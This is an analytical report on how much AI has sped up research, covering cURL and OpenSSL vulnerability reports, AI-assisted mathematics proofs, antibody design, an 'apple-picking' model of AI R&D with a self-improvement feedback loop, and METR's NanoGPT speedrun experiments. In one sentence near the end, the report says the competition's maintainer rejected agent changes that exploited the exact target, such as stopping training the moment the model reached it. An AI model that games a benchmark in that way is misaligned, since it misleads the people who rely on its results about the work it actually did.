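| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 26 |

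At that pace, cURL would end 2026 with about eight times as many reports as in 2025, and OpenSSL with about 11 times as many. The rise in important discoveries was probably smaller. Of the 15 cURL flaws marked as AI finds, 12 had a low severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of known vulnerabilities grew 45 percent in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers had used grew only 10 percent. However, attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public. Few of the reports at Firefox and Microsoft mention AI, so it is also unclear how much of the rise there is due to it. AI may have helped without being mentioned, or people may have searched harder.

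METR found that discovery in mathematics had probably sped up, but the speedup was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper reports a discovery. AI had also helped to solve three problems, one only in part, from well-known lists of open questions. The mathematician Paul Erdős left a much longer list, but nobody has reliable dates for the solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the website tracking his problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

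None of seven optimisation series showed a clear acceleration. The series cover the training time of two small AI models, text compression, the chess program Stockfish, two measures of progress on planning and scheduling problems, and the theoretical speed limit for multiplying matrices. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and a language model is credited with only one change, which made the program 0.6 percent faster. AI made a large contribution in one series, where an AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier on a standard data set, CIFAR-10, by about 23 percent, but people had made improvements of that size before.

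METR found this puzzling, because in January a research team had reported using AI to beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems it tried. METR suggests four possible reasons why some fields sped up more than others. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on anything else; Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and fixing them. Language models may be better at some kinds of problem, because of their training or the problems themselves. Companies may be keeping discoveries secret. Poor records can also hide an acceleration, since uncertain dates smooth out a sudden rise.

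If the difference is mostly due to spending, other fields could catch up as soon as somebody pays for the search, but if it is mostly due to difficulty, they will have to wait for better models.

Secrecy is most likely to matter in AI research, where a better training method is worth a lot of money. METR considers it quite plausible that AI companies are finding more and more improvements that they do not disclose. OpenAI has said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped make text generation more than 15 percent more efficient, but has not published the method. Anthropic has also restricted how much its public model Claude Fable 5 will help with developing advanced language models, so people outside the company may get less help than its staff. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate fits this explanation, although the company's chip supply was also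 growing quickly.

### Mathematics from August to December

The evidence for mathematics became much stronger within four months. In August OpenAI reported solving ten open problems with an internal version of its model Astra. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. In October the company published results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000.

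On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The written proof is more than 250,000 pages long, too long to referee quickly, but Alpöge also released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

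The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. They had to show that the code proves the right statement and that every step is valid. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Several separately written proof checkers then accepted the whole proof.

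On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. An internal Claude model built an operator that does not, so the answer is no. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch, and three checkers accepted it (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

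*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the broadest measure, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most discussed problems in the six months before December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

One of METR's seven optimisation series, on matrix multiplication, has also improved. The time needed to multiply two large matrices grows as a power of their size, and the six improvements after 2010 lowered the best proved exponent by only 0.0024, to 2.371339. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October results, includes a paper that lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25, a reduction about 50 times as large as those six combined. This is the only one of the seven series that a proof alone can advance. METR's data end in August, so some of the other series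 may have improved since then.

### What can mathematics tell us about other fields?

These results are the best evidence so far for the reasoning-driven account. With a large supply of capable thinking, AI made discoveries at many times the old rate, without new instruments or measurements. Counterexamples, which a program might find by trying many cases, made up only 21 percent of OpenAI's October results, and djbinder found a similar share among the most discussed problems.

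But mathematics needs only reasoning, so the results don't show how far reasoning can go in fields that need experiments. In a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that the methods will carry over and should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI.

Yudkowsky's argument is plausible for improvements that a computer can check in seconds, such as faster code. It is weaker when tests are expensive. At $1,000 per attempt, the top of the range that Leech and colleagues give, OpenAI's 4,000 attempts would have cost $4 million, assuming that failures cost as much as successes. If testing each attempt had required a $1 million training run, the tests would have cost $4 billion, or about $11 million per success. Training runs also give noisy results that may not hold for larger models,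 whereas a proof checker's result is definite.

Mathematics is also a poor test of whether AI can choose its own problems, since most of the famous ones had been open for decades. Even with the Riemann hypothesis, a person did more than choose the problem. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Alpöge says he pointed out the direction and Claude came up with the crucial chain of steps.

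We also don't yet know how much the new theorems will speed up anything else. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects that some would become useful once people understood the ideas behind them. Understanding a 250,000-page proof could take a long time unless AI also explains it.

### When the laboratory decides

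Antibody design shows what AI can add when only an experiment can show whether a design works. Antibodies are proteins that attach to a specific target, and many modern medicines are antibodies. Researchers usually find new ones by immunising animals or screening enormous collections of candidates.

In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), the company Chai Discovery used an AI model called Chai-2 to design up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 target proteins. When a laboratory made and tested the designs, about 16 percent attached to their targets, and half of the targets had at least one working design. Going from design to test results took less than two weeks.

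Earlier computational methods had succeeded less than 0.1 percent of the time, so researchers would have needed more than 1,000 tests on average to find one design that attached to its target. With Chai-2 they needed about six. This is strong evidence that better predictions can replace most of the experiments in a search. But Chai-2, like AlphaFold, learned from protein structures that experimenters had measured. Attaching to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine, which takes years of trials.

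The failures were also unevenly distributed across targets. If each design had an independent 16 percent chance of working, 20 designs would have produced at least one success for 97 percent of targets (1 − 0.84^20), but the actual figure was 50 percent. Some targets were evidently much harder for Chai-2 than others, and testing more designs might not have helped much with the hardest ones.

### How the apple-picking model works

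An agent that finds some things easily and others almost never can make real discoveries without speeding up research for long. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot in an orchard. The robot picks low apples faster and more cheaply than a person, and may find some that people missed, but it can't reach the high ones.

Suppose agents can reach 60 percent of the possible improvements to an algorithm, and people can reach all of them. For the same money, agents search five times as fast. The longer either of them searches, the fewer improvements are left to find, so each further dollar finds less. The share of improvements still unfound is then:

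share unfound = 0.6 × e^(−5*g* − *h*) + 0.4 × e^(−*h*)

Here *g* is spending on agents and *h* is spending on people. One unit of spending is the amount people alone would need to find 63 percent of the improvements, leaving 37 percent (1/*e*) unfound. The first term covers the improvements that both agents and people can find, so spending on either shrinks it. Only spending on people shrinks the second term.

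| Units spent | Unfound, people only | Unfound, agents only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 14% | 40% |

Agents lead at first, but people catch up at about 0.9 units of spending, and agents working alone always leave at least 40 percent of the improvements unfound. A company would therefore do best to start with agents and switch to people later, in this example after 0.36 units, when half of all the improvements are still unfound. Agents can find only a fifth of those, but they search five times as fast, so at that point a dollar buys the same progress from either. After that, people make more progress per dollar because agents have less and less left to find.

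People working alone would have needed 0.69 units to find the first half, so the agents saved the company about half the cost. But people then need another 0.69 units to halve what remains, as they would have without the agents. The company is further ahead, but its research is no faster than before. In growth models with a single stock of ideas, by contrast, better AI speeds up all later research.

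Now suppose a new model can reach 70 percent of the improvements. It quickly finds most of the newly reachable ones, and then it runs out of new ones too. Each new model therefore brings a jump in progress, while running the old model for twice as long adds very little because it has already found nearly everything it can.

In practice the jumps may be hard to see, because companies release models often and people also use AI to speed up their own work. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 agents could advance a well-studied optimisation problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work. A team of 100 people would do a month of one person's work in less than two hours. But a company has many such problems and could run agents on all of them at once. The average pace could then stay higher for as long as better models kept arriving every few months.

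### When could the jumps feed on one another?

If the improvements are to AI itself, they help build the next model, which may then find improvements that earlier models couldn't. Cunningham and Shetty show that this loop sustains itself only if each extension of the agents' reach leads to a larger extension in the next model. That depends on how many new improvements come within reach and how much they improve the next model.

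Suppose a new model extends the agents' reach by ten percentage points, and every point gained adds 0.6 points to the next model's reach. The later gains shrink towards zero, starting with 6 points, then 3.6, then 2.2. Including the original ten, the gains total 25 points, so agents that started at 60 percent end up at 85. If every point added 1.2 instead, the first three gains would be 10, 12 and 14.4 points, and the next model would bring the agents' reach to 100 percent.

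The example assumes that improvements are spread evenly from easy to hard. If many are only slightly too hard for the agents, the loop can accelerate. If the next useful idea is much harder than anything agents have found, the loop stalls until people find it. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that a model's initial training has relatively few easy improvements left, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and the software around a model, where feedback is quick.

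The model leaves out several things that could change its conclusions. It omits the help that AI gives to people, which might speed them up permanently. It also assumes that human discoveries do not create new easy ones, but a new kind of network probably comes with many small improvements that agents could find, so people and agents could keep supplying each other with work. However, the model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which could slow progress.

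Mathematics shows how quickly AI can become able to help solve harder problems. When Cunningham and Shetty wrote in April, Terence Tao had said that AI was solving the easiest Erdős problems, about 50 of them, and that some 600 remained. He thought the next big improvement in models might add a few more. Seven months later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a much harder problem. The model can represent this growth as a series of jumps, but it does not predict their size.

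### A test on the NanoGPT speedrun

A public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a more detailed record of who found what. Competitors try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes through 77 successive improvements.

People invented Muon in this competition, and it cut the training time by 21 percent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The gains credited to AI are far smaller. A system from the company Hiverge saved about 1.2 percent by replacing slow loops with faster library code, and one called Locus saved about 0.9 percent by merging two operations on the chip. In April, METR (2026) rated all 77 records by how hard their ideas would have been to find, and it rated none of the four credited to AI as deep. A fifth AI record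 had appeared by August, and the five account for little of the overall progress.

The comparison with Muon is unfair, which weakens this evidence for the apple-picking model. Muon dates from October 2024, when much larger gains were still available. The 64 records set between January 2025 and April 2026, almost all of them by people, cut the training time by 57 percent, or about 1.3 percent each on average. The AI gains are ordinary by that standard. METR also warns that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. All four are also credited in part to a human partner, and nobody has said how many attempts failed. One of the agents noticed that the code had been ignoring a setting for months, which all the human competitors had missed.

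Agents could also contribute a great deal without deep ideas. METR attributes about a 21-fold speedup to shallow and moderate ideas, and only a 1.5-fold speedup to deep ones. However, many of the simpler steps consisted of applying a method that someone else had worked hard to develop. Agents in TasteVal also applied existing methods, and none of their submissions contained a new invention.

Agents find more where people have searched less, as the apple-picking model predicts. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on improving nanochat, his own small model. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training roughly 11 percent faster. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them novel research.

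### How much money should go to agents?

In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to measure what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. Agents make more progress on smaller budgets, and people make more on larger ones. In the worked example, the horizon is about 0.9 units.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most successful competitors about six of their records. Those records took about 142 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, and made training 9.8 percent faster. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other records to get a cost of about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 percent improvement. That cost stayed roughly the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This fits the apple-picking model's assumption that people keep making proportional progress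 at a steady rate, though METR doubts that it would hold over a much wider range.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 and five days each, starting from a record set in March 2026. It chose a recent record because the models had memorized some of the later records when they started from an older one. Competitors measure progress in fractions of a second and training times vary from run to run, so METR timed the models' solutions again.

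GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains were noise. The two best models did better, but still much worse than people would have done with the same money.

| | Real gain | Share of the gain fit to keep | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | 60% | $3,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | 50% | $2,300 |
| People with $10,000, at METR's estimated rate | About 4% | | |

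The competition's maintainer judged which changes were worth keeping. He admired one by GPT-5.5, which used timings of each training step to redesign the program that feeds text to the chips. He rejected changes that exploited the exact target, such as stopping training the first time the model reached it. Most of the other changes were what he called "fiddling with knobs" and were less useful for other models.

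The agents' progress slowed as they spent more, as the apple-picking model predicts. But three of the newer models were still finding small gains after spending thousands of dollars, so they had not hit a hard limit. METR's test setup may also explain some of the weakness. The agents had constant access to 32 chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs. METR thinks a more economical setup would save money but wouldn't help the agents find much more improvement.

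Human competitors needed far fewer experiments than the agents. One competitor METR interviewed spent about $3,000 on compute for 18 records, or less than $200 each. The agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments to make as much progress as one or two human records usually do. One competitor said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", which supports the reasoning-driven account, at least for experiments that take only a couple of minutes. It also suggests that the agents chose their experiments poorly rather than ran too few.

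The horizons are rough because they depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 would fall to $120 if people could gain 1 percent for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if the same gain cost them $10,000. The results also do not show how much faster a person could work with an agent's help, because METR tested agents working alone.

The newest models in the test were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Several later models got more out of each experiment than Opus 4.8 did in TasteVal, so they would probably do better here too. If the apple-picking model is right, they should find another percent or two and then slow down. But an AI model whose returns fell no faster than people's would never reach the point where it was better to spend the money on people, so it would have no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this became true across all of frontier AI research, that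 research would count as automated under many definitions.
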